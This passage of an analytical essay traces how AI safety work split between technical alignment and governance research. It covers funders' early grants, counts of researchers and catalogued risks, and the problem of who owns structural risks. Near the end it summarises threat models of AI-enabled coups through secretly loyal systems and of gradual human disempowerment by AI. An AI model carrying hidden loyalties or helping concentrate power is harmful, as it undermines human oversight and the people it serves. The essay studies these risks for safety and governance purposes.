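FLI went further than MIRI by putting rough percentages on a division of labor. According to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), it invited research proposals on January 22, 2015, for a $10 million program funded by Elon Musk. In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI expected to spend about 50 percent of the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics together, and 15 percent on education, though the final shares would depend on the applications.

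The largest grants, of up to $1.5 million, were for research centers on AI policy and forecasting. FLI wanted these centers to compare possible policies and ask, for example, whether anyone could enforce them or verify compliance. It did not mention races between developers in the call.

That July, FLI chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The only center grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom. It was about 21 percent of the total, close to the share FLI had expected to spend on policy. Grants for conferences and education came to about 6 percent, well below the expected 15 percent.

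Some of the smaller grants also funded work on social questions. One went to a study of who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and another to a study of AI's effects on the economy. Seth Baum's project included both technical and social work. He planned to model the steps by which people might build a superintelligence, and to calculate how much government rules and technical safety measures would each help.

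FLI gave applicants a longer list of topics in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, with structural risks in several places:

- Under economics, it asked what makes software markets winner-take-all and whether existing antitrust rules would still work.
- Under law and ethics, it asked whether autonomous weapons might make governments less reluctant to fight, or start wars by accident.
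- Under forecasting, it cited the 2013 race model for the idea that several competing AI projects might carry a higher risk of accidents than one.
- Under policy, it asked what happens when one country restricts a technology while others invest heavily in it.

FLI thanked MIRI for its technical agenda and Muehlhauser for a list of strategic projects, so it drew on both halves of MIRI's earlier work. FLI had clearly thought about structural risks, but it did not treat them as one subject. An economist answering its question about antitrust would have had no reason to look at its question about races.

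FLI's organizers did not tell AI researchers to leave AI's effects on society to others, either. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial." Tegmark was FLI's president, and Dewey, who worked at FHI, helped run the grants competition.

Bostrom's center, shared between Oxford and Cambridge, nearly took on the work that MIRI had given up. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that the center promised in its grant application to study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic implications of very powerful systems and the best policy responses. The announcement describes the money as supporting both policy and technical research, and Bostrom hoped it would help Oxford build the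 world's largest group of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts working on the subject.

Bostrom described the dangers to the press in terms close to the usual pair of misuse and accidents. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he warned that unregulated development could bring dangers from "bad actors," such as irresponsible governments, and from the capability of the technology itself.

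AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, was a much smaller recipient. MIRI had been contributing to it but planned to stop when the money it had set aside ran out. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, thanked FLI for $49,310 and FHI for $8,700. Together the grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over. So other funders did pay for some of the strategic work that MIRI was leaving, though in this case on a tiny budget.

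### How accidents became the main subject

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to FLI's grants. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains the decision, describes the risks from AI as "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents," the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe later found too narrow. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research would matter and wanted to support people from a variety of backgrounds. The directions it found most promising were forecasting and several technical topics, such as making systems transparent and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar situations.

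Open Philanthropy also disclosed ties among the people involved. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of a staff member who took part in its decision. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent organization at the time. Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, was now advising Open Philanthropy on the proposals. A group this small could have agreed in conversation on who would do what, so the lack of a signed agreement is weak evidence against an unwritten one.

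In May 2016, Karnofsky argued for treating AI as a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to support both technical research and work on strategy and policy. He again emphasized misuse and accidents, but added a third kind of risk, which could come from widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse. For example, automation might cost people their jobs and increase inequality. Karnofsky recognized this structural risk but expected Open Philanthropy to give it less attention than the other two, so the funder deliberately gave this part of the category a lower priority.

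A month later, Amodei, Steinhardt and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," but limited the paper to accidents. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that appears when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about how the system learns, or make other mistakes in building it. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments.

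Amodei and his co-authors were defining the scope of a paper, and they did not say who would study economics or policy. But the paper became a standard introduction to AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that the original paper sorts problems by where in the technical design process something went wrong. Someone who learned the subject from that paper would have no category for a race between companies, since each company may build exactly what it meant to build.

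Machine learning researchers themselves later expanded what counted as AI safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, included "systemic safety," which concerns the wider setting in which people use AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of cyberattacks that AI makes more dangerous, and notes that Hendrycks and his colleagues defined safety more broadly than the 2016 paper had. Hendrycks's group had much the same training as Amodei's, so training alone did not determine how either group defined safety.

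### Careers and the governance agenda

Career advisers sorted people more directly than funders did. By 2017, 80,000 Hours was suggesting that readers who worried about AI consider technical research, strategy and policy work, or a supporting role. It listed a good chance of getting into a leading doctoral program in machine learning as one sign that technical research might suit them. It treated the danger of an arms race as a subject for policy. A strong mathematician who followed this advice could have ended up in alignment and assumed that others were being steered toward work on arms races.

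This fits the defense better than anything in MIRI's early plans, because 80,000 Hours was matching people to problems by skill. But it only gave advice and could not make anyone take the other jobs.

In 2018 Dafoe, who was building a governance research group at FHI, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which separated AI governance from technical AI safety. He wanted governance researchers to consider dangers such as war between great powers and the loss of human values through competition. He and Zwetsloot called such dangers structural the following year.

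A plan to divide the work would also have needed the people taking over structural risk to say what they would do. Dafoe's agenda came closest to this, but he published it five years after MIRI's decision and two years after *Concrete Problems*, so neither could have relied on it. It gave later technical researchers a better reason to think that somebody had taken responsibility for structural risk, though whether governance researchers then did the work is a separate question.

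### When an unplanned division works

A division of labor can be good without being planned. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined scientists choosing between two methods for solving the same problem. If they all pick the method that looks more promising, nobody tries the other, even though the last few people on the popular method add very little. Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit for themselves can divide themselves between the methods better than scientists who only want to use the best one, because each would get a larger share of the credit if a less crowded method worked.

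This invented example follows his approach. Suppose there are 100 scientists and at most one of two methods can work. If n people use method A, it succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 20). Method B is half as likely to succeed with the same number of people. The people who used the successful method share the credit equally.

| How scientists choose | Using A | Using B | Chance that one method succeeds |
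|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone seeks the most credit | 73 | 27 | 64% |
| A planner chooses the best split | 62 | 38 | 65% |
| Everyone seeks credit, but B earns a third as much | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Credit seekers do almost as well as the planner, without anyone being in charge. But this depends on colleagues giving equal credit for a success with either method. If they give a success with B only a third as much credit, nobody wants to be the first to try it. One person using B would have a 1.4 percent chance of success, which at a third of the credit is worth about 0.47 percent, slightly less than the 0.5 percent from a hundredth share of A's 50 percent chance.

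Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which can look unfair to a team that finishes a week later. Strevens argued that the rule encourages scientists to divide themselves efficiently between projects when making the same discovery twice would add little for society.

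AI safety didn't meet several of the conditions for these arguments. Kitcher's scientists use different methods to reach the same goal, so if one method succeeds, the other is unnecessary. Alignment and structural risk are different problems, and solving alignment would not prevent the war Byrnes describes.

Technical and strategic work also earned unequal credit. MIRI said that mathematics wins academics' attention more easily, since a famous mathematician noticed its theorem within hours while strategic research often got little response. The priority rule does little to help, because it rewards discoveries, and if a race never starts, it is hard to say who prevented it, let alone who did so first.

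The models also assume that scientists know roughly how likely each project is to succeed and how many other people are working on it. MIRI knew what the few other organizations in its field were doing in 2013, so it met the second condition fairly well. A student entering a much larger field in 2020 would have known less. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that scientists in such models may divide the work badly if they can see only some of their colleagues' choices.

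The models rely on known chances of success, and nobody knew those for structural work. They also assume diminishing returns. If returns instead follow an S-curve, the first few people on a neglected project would earn little credit, so people who want credit would stay with the popular problem.

Funders can correct for some of this by paying people to do work that brings little prestige. FLI did so when it reserved center grants for policy. Funders can also compare two very different problems, which scientists competing for credit within one discipline have little reason to do. But they can easily overlook a category that no one has named.

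### What people planned and what they didn't

Between 2013 and 2015, a few organizations that knew one another planned part of the division of labor, so it was not entirely an explanation people came up with afterward. MIRI said in advance that it would leave outreach and most strategic research to others. FLI then paid for some of that research, and Bostrom's center agreed to study strategy and policy.

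These organizations did not hand over structural risk as a distinct subject. MIRI handed over a mixture of forecasting, explanation, philosophy and publicity, of which races and incentives were a small part. FLI divided structural questions among several subjects, and Open Philanthropy mostly described the danger as misuse and accidents. Until Dafoe's agenda in 2018, none of them assigned most of these risks to a single field.

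The plan also involved very few people. MIRI had four full-time technical researchers in early 2015. Most of the machine learning researchers who took up safety later had no part in MIRI's arrangement with FHI, and they could choose a problem from *Concrete Problems* without thinking about who was studying the rest. Their division of labor mostly emerged from separate choices, which funders and career advisers influenced. Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to set structural risks aside was another separate choice, not a handover like MIRI's.

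The strongest version of the defense, that technical researchers deliberately left structural risk to better-qualified people, is therefore true of hardly anyone before 2018. Muehlhauser came closest, but he thought few people anywhere were qualified, and he wanted his mathematicians to learn strategy too.

In its 2013 and 2014 plans, MIRI also didn't set a date for checking whether FHI or anyone else was studying races. FLI did require its grantees to report once a year. It could learn from those reports whether Bostrom's center was keeping its promises, but not whether anyone was working on a question that no grant covered.

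## Whether AI governance research took up structural risk

Dafoe's 2018 agenda gave technical researchers a field to point to when asked who was studying arms races. But the agenda only proposed research, and the division-of-labor defense holds only if governance researchers carried it out. They had many other problems to work on.

### What governance researchers set out to do

AI governance research began without most of the experts its researchers wanted. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that social scientists, with the partial exception of economists, had been slow to study AI. They also noted that many efforts to make AI beneficial focused on a single company or country. That focus suits a problem one company can fix alone, such as accidental bias in an algorithm, but it doesn't suit a race between companies or countries.

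They wrote that a shared rule would need people to define the problem in roughly the same way and agree where to draw the lines. It would also need someone with the technical means to monitor those lines and enough political power to punish anyone who crosses them.

In 2020 Dafoe explained how he expected governance research to help. Many people came to the subject picturing a single superintelligent system. He wanted them to also consider that AI might develop as a large and varied population of systems, or as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, changes the economy and warfare even if no individual system is very powerful. He thought these two pictures made structural risks easier to see.

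Dafoe estimated that about 80 percent of the value of governance research lies outside its written results. He thought this value came mainly from training people, giving them credibility and connecting experts in different subjects, so that someone competent is available when a president or chief executive has to make a decision. For technical safety research, he put that share above 50 percent. He predicted that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but he thought that people who tried to write one would be better prepared for real negotiations.

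If he was right, a list of publications misses most of what the field has achieved. This also makes the field hard to judge from outside, because researchers quietly preparing for a negotiation may publish as little about it as researchers who have ignored the subject. Outsiders could tell the two groups apart only after leaders had negotiated, and only if someone had recorded who advised them.

One of Dafoe's readers asked whether AI governance meant all non-technical work on AI risk. Someone answering for the field called this basically their favorite definition, though they found it unsatisfying to define a field by what it leaves out. The reader doubted that the same expertise would help with both a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and the effects of ordinary AI on inequality. The answer was that the field was young and would specialize later.

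Under that definition, structural risk belongs to governance whether or not anyone in the field studies it. A technical researcher can therefore truthfully call races "a governance problem" without knowing of anyone who works on them.

### What the field worked on

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the best-known governance research concerned the most capable models and the few companies that build them. It dealt mainly with computing power, tests of models, companies' own safety policies and government regulation. These subjects differ considerably in how much they affect competition.

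Computing power offers the most direct way to influence many developers at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can control AI through its chips, because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A limit on chips affects every developer who needs them, so governments could use it to slow a whole race, though they can also use it to try to win. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly to keep its technological lead. Whether that makes China give up or try harder is itself a structural question.

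Model evaluations test what a particular system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. They don't show how competitors will respond when a company releases that system, or how thousands of copies of it will behave when they trade with one another. But if several companies or governments agreed to stop at the same test result, they could use evaluations to monitor that limit.

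In their safety frameworks, companies promise to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once it reaches a certain level of capability. Each framework covers only the company that wrote it, and may let that company do less because of competition. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That makes sense for a company that expects to fall behind if it alone is careful, but if every company reserved the same right, one careless developer could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

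Outsiders have criticized such promises mostly one company at a time. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and could not tell which body inside the company could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. A published assessment puts some pressure on companies if customers and job applicants read it, but if a company responded by pausing, its competitors would still catch up.

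Regulation does more to address competition, even when each rule applies to a single developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, requirements to report to the government, and ways to enforce both. If every company in a market has to run the same tests, none gains an advantage by skipping them. In the 2013 race model, such a law would set a minimum for the safety level s, so weaker teams could not win by going below it.

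A measure that concerns single developers can still reduce a structural risk if it also binds their competitors. National laws bind competitors only within a country's borders, so they can ease a race between companies while leaving a race between countries largely unchanged.

### What companies and governments are asked to assess

The European Union has gone further than most governments in telling AI companies which dangers to look for. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a way to comply, and companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

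- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Each of these concerns what one model might do or help someone do, so none is a structural risk. The AI Act uses "systemic" for risks that come from very capable models and could spread widely, which is a different idea from structural risk.

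Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A company could decide to assess whether its model concentrates power, but the code doesn't require every signatory to do so. It also doesn't require a company to estimate whether releasing a model will push competitors to cut corners. A company would be badly placed to make that estimate because it knows little about its competitors' plans and has an interest in the answer. A regulator that received information from all the companies could make a better estimate.

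The code still affects competition as other regulation does, by setting a common standard for rivals. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's own duties apply to companies that don't sign.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has a category called systemic risks, which covers the labor market and human autonomy. In the 2025 edition, the category covered six subjects, including market concentration. The 2026 edition focused on emerging risks from the most capable AI, so the change doesn't mean that concern about monopolies had ended.

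Elsewhere, the 2026 report describes competition as a pressure on developers to put speed ahead of managing risk, and treats it as something that makes other risks worse. This is close to the view in the *Clarifications* essay that structure is a way of looking at any risk. The practical drawback is that readers won't find a race on the report's list of risks.

### Counting the people

In the toy model of two kinds of researcher, the case for specialization depends on how many people are on each side. An estimate based on lists of organizations put the number of people working full time in 2022 at roughly 300 on technical AI safety and 100 on the rest of AI safety. An updated version in September 2025 put the numbers at about 600 and 500.

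The person who made both estimates found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then judged from their websites how many of their staff worked on safety. Among people at those organizations who disagreed, some thought the counts were too low and others too high. The list gave a technical lab at Berkeley 10 people, but a researcher there would have said 18. It gave a center at Cambridge 25 governance staff, but a researcher there thought that perhaps only a quarter of its work was specifically about the most advanced AI. The technical list also includes one organization twice, and both lists leave out people who study safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations.

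Some of the growth since 2022 may therefore come from better counting. But the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a separate and equally rough measure, also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

In the toy model, a governance researcher is twice as good at structural work as a technical researcher, so all 600 technical researchers should stay where they are if at least 300 governance researchers work on structural risk. In 2022, keeping all 300 technical researchers in place would have required 150 governance researchers, more than the whole governance field had. By 2025 the field had 500 people, which was enough if at least 60 percent of them worked on structural risk. If only 100 did, then in the model 200 technical researchers should switch to structural work.

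The count can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it sorts governance organizations by activity, such as research or advocacy, and not by the risks they study. Three government bodies, the European AI Office and the AI institutes of Britain and the United States, account for 85 of the 489 people on the list. Much of their work is testing individual models or supervising the companies that make them.

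The technical list is a little more informative. It has about 100 people at organizations that mainly evaluate models and 11 in groups working on the alignment of many agents at once. Some people in the other categories probably study groups of agents too, but they are unlikely to number close to 100.

Spending is harder to compare than staff. Technical projects often pay for a lot of computing power, while governance projects mostly pay salaries, so equal budgets wouldn't mean equal numbers of people. Some grants, such as the 2015 grant to Bostrom's center, also covered both kinds of work.

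### Counting the risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from other people's lists. It now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 kinds. These are the figures for the kinds closest to structural risk, with two technical ones for comparison:

| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all listed risks |
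|---|---|---|
| AI that is unreliable or not capable enough | 56% | 8% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 49% | 7% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 4% |
| Failures of governance | 27% | 4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% | 1% |
| Interactions among AI agents | 7% | 3% |

Writers on AI risk mention two structural harms, concentrated power and inequality, almost as often as misaligned AI. They mention competition much less often, even though race models predict that competition makes many of the other risks worse.

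The repository's first version appeared in 2024 and covered 43 documents. Only 12 percent of them mentioned competition, which surprised the project's leader, Peter Slattery, as he told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The rise to 21 percent means that the number of documents mentioning competition grew from about 5 to about 16. If the team hasn't reclassified the original documents, roughly 11 of the 31 it added mention competition, a much higher share than before. But authors and other experts suggested many of the added documents, so the increase may partly reflect who made suggestions.

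Only about five documents mention interactions among agents, yet these interactions make up 3 percent of all the listed risks, three times the share for competition. The two columns can give different impressions because a specialized report can list dozens of risks on a subject that most other writers leave out.

The team's sorting method probably makes competition look rarer than it is. Each risk goes into one category, so if a writer describes an unreliable product and adds that the company was in a hurry, the entry may count only as unreliability. The team separately labeled each risk by what caused the harm, attributing 42 percent to AI, 38 percent to people and 20 percent to something else or to no clear cause. It acknowledges that many risks come from interactions, which is much the same objection Zwetsloot and Dafoe made to looking only at the last step before a harm.

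The team also started from an existing classification of risks from language models and added categories for risks that did not fit, including competitive races and failures of governance. Anyone who had used the older classification as a checklist would have missed these risks.

None of this measures how much research was done. The repository gives a document that names arms races in one line the same weight as one that analyzes them for fifty pages. It also excludes lists about a single domain, so a specialist report on military AI might not appear in it.

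### Counting the laws

Some of the same researchers have examined what governments and standards bodies do about each kind of risk. They used an archive of AI laws, proposals, standards and similar documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In a trial run, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose one model to classify more than 950. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* extended the classification to over 1,000 documents.

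According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, concentration of power and interactions among agents are among the five kinds of risk that the fewest documents cover. Security, privacy, reliability and transparency are among the best covered. Competition is in neither group, so it ranks somewhere from sixth to nineteenth out of 24.

Concentration of power is therefore common in lists of risks but rare in laws and proposals about AI. This could mean that lawmakers haven't taken up a problem experts have named, but it could also reflect differences between the two collections. Most of the archive is American, and most of the American documents are federal proposals, whereas the lists of risks come from researchers, companies and governments in many countries. The archive also includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so it would exclude an ordinary antitrust law,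 even though such a law might do more to prevent an AI monopoly than anything in the archive.

The classifications are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on the archive as of March 23, 2026, reports that a systematic check of the language model's work is still under way. The Initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model had misinterpreted "governance failure," so that category's high rank shouldn't be used as evidence. The model also tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance language. That error would inflate the apparent coverage, which suggests that the low ranks are more trustworthy than the high ones.

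*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. It scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk, giving 0 if a document ignored the risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it included some measures against it and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks received almost no coverage. Companies' voluntary policies covered dangers from the most advanced AI best.

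One person assigned these scores, and averaging them makes specialized rules look worse than they are. A law that dealt perfectly with 6 of the 29 risks and ignored the others would average only 0.62, even though a law on bioweapons, for example, isn't meant to protect jobs. The finding about enforcement is more useful, since *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* reports hardly any enforcement for any kind of risk. Punishing people who break the rules was also the last condition Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed in 2019.

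### Research on competition and power

All these counts understate what the best work has covered, because a few good papers on a subject barely affect a percentage. Some governance researchers studied competition directly, including Dafoe, who worked with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager on models of risky technology races between states.

One objection Dafoe received was that competition often makes products safer. Parents pay more for safe baby products, so companies compete to provide them. Sometimes customers don't care about safety, and then companies don't either. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took it. On this view, competition makes AI too dangerous only because much of the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor developers.

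Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but he argued that competitors can also accept too much risk to themselves. A standard model of contests shows how. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In equilibrium each spends 25. Their chances are equal, as they would be if each had spent 1, but together they have spent half the value of the prize. If they compete by reducing their own safety margins instead of spending money, they both take a large risk and gain nothing by it. When one competitor is so far ahead that extra effort hardly affects the result, neither has much reason to take that risk.

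The difference matters for policy. If the whole problem is harm to outsiders, making companies pay for the damage they cause might solve it. Dafoe's argument implies that companies could still race too hard even if they paid for all of that damage.

Other researchers designed institutions to change rivals' incentives. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international body that would certify whether countries supervise AI properly. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from countries that failed certification. A government that kept its rules weak to attract developers would lose access to foreign markets, so its exporters would have a reason to demand stronger rules. On paper, the proposal supplies the penalty that most existing rules lack, but it depends on large economies being willing to turn away trade.

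Governance researchers also wrote about international control, including Zaidi and Dafoe's study of nuclear weapons, and about ways to verify compliance with international agreements. Much of that work required engineers, so some of it came from technical AI governance.

Research on seizures of power is newer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to take over a country needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group might be able to seize power with almost no one else's cooperation. A leader could have systems built to obey him alone, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people in a company or government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

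A coup is partly misuse, since it needs someone who wants to carry it out. The structural part is the loss of a safeguard that depended on many people. Each army or ministry might replace staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, and together these decisions could remove the safeguard without anyone intending it. Several of the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest also involve both fields, since checking a model for secret loyalties is a technical job and deciding who may check it is a governance question.

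Economists have the longest record, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's exception implied. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, held a conference on AI in 2017 and published the papers as a book two years later. The papers covered subjects including growth, jobs, inequality and market power. These are structural harms or can lead to them, but few economists were then studying an AI race that might end in catastrophe.

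Economists have begun to study structural risk. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, includes the distribution of decision-making power, rivalry between countries and safety risks among its main challenges. Fudenberg and Koh's models of AI races followed in 2026. A technical researcher who set races aside in 2026 could name economists working on them, while one who did so in 2016 would have found little beyond the 2013 race model, which came from people close to the technical field.

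### Why single developers received so much attention

Governance researchers have done some of the structural work, but the field seems to have put more effort into studying individual models and companies. One likely reason is demand from policymakers. Governments became alarmed about advanced AI in 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. The number of people in non-technical safety work began to grow faster around then. Officials newly responsible for a technology want to know which systems are dangerous and what to require of the companies that make them, and researchers who answer those questions get hired.

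Research on verifying international agreements grew before any government had an agreement that needed it, so demand doesn't explain everything. Some people were clearly willing to work on structural problems before officials asked them to.

Funders may have had a similar influence. Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to give less attention to harms that involve neither accidents nor misuse, and a young field that depends on a few funders tends to follow their priorities. One would need to see the proposals that funders turned down to tell whether money was the obstacle. If funders rejected many good proposals about races and concentrated power, researchers were willing but lacked support, whereas if they received hardly any, the cause was what researchers chose to propose.

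It is also easier to get data about a model than about competition. An evaluator with access to a model can test it and publish the results within weeks. Evidence that a company skipped a test because it feared a rival is usually in private messages, and even the federal investigators of the Tempe crash did not establish whether pressure from competitors had played a part. Economists fit this explanation too, since they studied jobs and wages early, and governments have measured both for generations.

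The remaining possibility is that governance researchers judged tractability as technical researchers had, and set structural risk aside because their existing tools did not fit it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that documents may cover some risks more because suitable technical or legal frameworks already exist, or because those risks fit concepts that regulators already use. A lawyer can adapt rules on privacy or product safety to AI, but has no comparable model for a market in which millions of AI agents trade with one another.

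These explanations are hard to separate because they predict nearly the same pattern. Regulators ask about the risks they already have concepts for, funders support questions that look answerable, and data accumulates where people have been working. But the explanations call for different remedies. More money would be enough if researchers have good ideas that nobody pays for. If they lack data or ways to monitor competitors, somebody has to create those first, which often means measuring computing power, testing large groups of models together or searching models for hidden loyalties. Governance researchers can't do most of that without technical colleagues, so they may lack the tools they need if technical researchers leave the whole problem to them.

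## Risks that no one owned

Some structural risks may have belonged to neither technical safety nor governance. An alignment researcher could leave a problem to governance researchers, who could leave it to regulators, who might never have thought of it as their responsibility. The division-of-labor defense fails for such a risk because it depends on someone else working on the problem.

### What it takes to own a risk

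The owner of a risk is a person or body with the mandate, skills and resources to reduce it, and who is answerable if they don't. That gives four tests:

- Mandate: reducing the risk is part of their job, under a law, a charter or a contract.
- Skills: they know how to work on it, or employ people who do.
- Resources: they have enough money, staff, information and authority to make a difference.
- Answerability: if they do nothing, somebody can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

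According to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), answerability requires that people know in advance who is in charge and can identify and punish bad conduct afterward. A researcher who studies arms races out of interest may have the skills and a grant, but she can switch subjects next year without failing in any duty.

A risk can have an owner and still see little progress. Uber owned the risk that its test cars posed to pedestrians, since it ran the program and could change it, but it neglected that risk. The US government owned the problem of telling Soviet nuclear tests from earthquakes and spent heavily on it, yet it stayed partly unsolved for decades. By contrast, the treaty against biological weapons that came into force in 1975 gave no international body the job of checking whether countries obeyed it.

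The remedy for an unaddressed risk depends on whether it has an owner. An owner who is negligent needs pressure, while one who doesn't yet know how to solve the problem needs research. If there is no owner, research may produce good ideas that nobody has the authority to use.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands". Thompson disliked the two usual answers, blaming whoever was at the top or blaming everybody together. He argued that individual officials could still be responsible for what they had knowingly helped to cause. Papers on AI still cite him, including *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023).

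Different people may also define a machine learning system's task, collect the data, train the model, deploy it and monitor it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that the most visible cause of a failure is often far from where someone made the important decision. In the Tempe crash, the most visible cause was an operator looking at her phone, but other people had decided how to supervise her.

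Companies can also have risks that are no one's job to manage. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), engineers may think they are responsible for a product's quality and safety, and managers for revenue, so neither group looks after the product's wider effects on people's lives. The paper recommends "a concrete division of labor," in which the people involved agree on who will do what. Technical safety and governance researchers mostly never made such an agreement about structural risk.

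AI adds a second difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine learns to do something its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. Groups of AI agents can create both difficulties at once. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a single action may result from a user's request, a developer's standing instructions, the model's own output and the behavior of other agents.

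In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell use accountability to classify every way that AI could harm a whole society. They first ask whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, they sort the harm into one of five types, from surprises to deliberate attacks, based on what the group expected and intended. If not, the harm belongs to a type they call "diffusion of responsibility."

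Their real-life example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in and reverse the damage. Within weeks, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in any major stock whose price moved too far too fast. They did this without waiting to find out who was to blame, though prosecutors later convicted one trader of market manipulation that had contributed to the crash.

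Structural risks are especially prone to diffusion of responsibility because people tend to excuse anyone who can show that the harm would have happened without them. When a harm is structural, everyone involved can truthfully say this, since changing one actor's behavior would not have prevented it. In a forum post on structural risk, Justin gives the example of crude oil, which has contributed to rising seas, belligerent oil states and city smog. No individual decision explains all of these harms.

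Someone can own a risk, meaning they are responsible for managing it in advance, even if nobody would deserve the blame afterward. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The lead in one meal may be too little for anyone to notice, yet small amounts from many meals can slowly damage people's mental health. There is no obvious culprit, but American regulators own the risk because they test food and set limits. In 2023, Critch and Russell noted that the United States had no agency with comparable powers over algorithms.

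### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and several co-authors described a structural risk in 2025 that seems designed to escape ownership. They called it gradual disempowerment. People slowly lose influence over the economy, the government and culture, even though no AI system is plotting against them and each one does what its users ask. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

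1. Economies and governments mostly serve human interests, though they often fail particular people.
2. They do so partly because people vote, because people decide what to buy, and because institutions depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people.
4. Competition speeds up the change. A trading firm that uses AI beats its rivals and a politician with AI advisers wins elections, so others copy them.
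5. Trouble spreads between systems. For example, companies that no longer need workers may still have the money to influence a government.
6. People eventually lose so much influence that they can't get it back. In the extreme case, humanity dies out.

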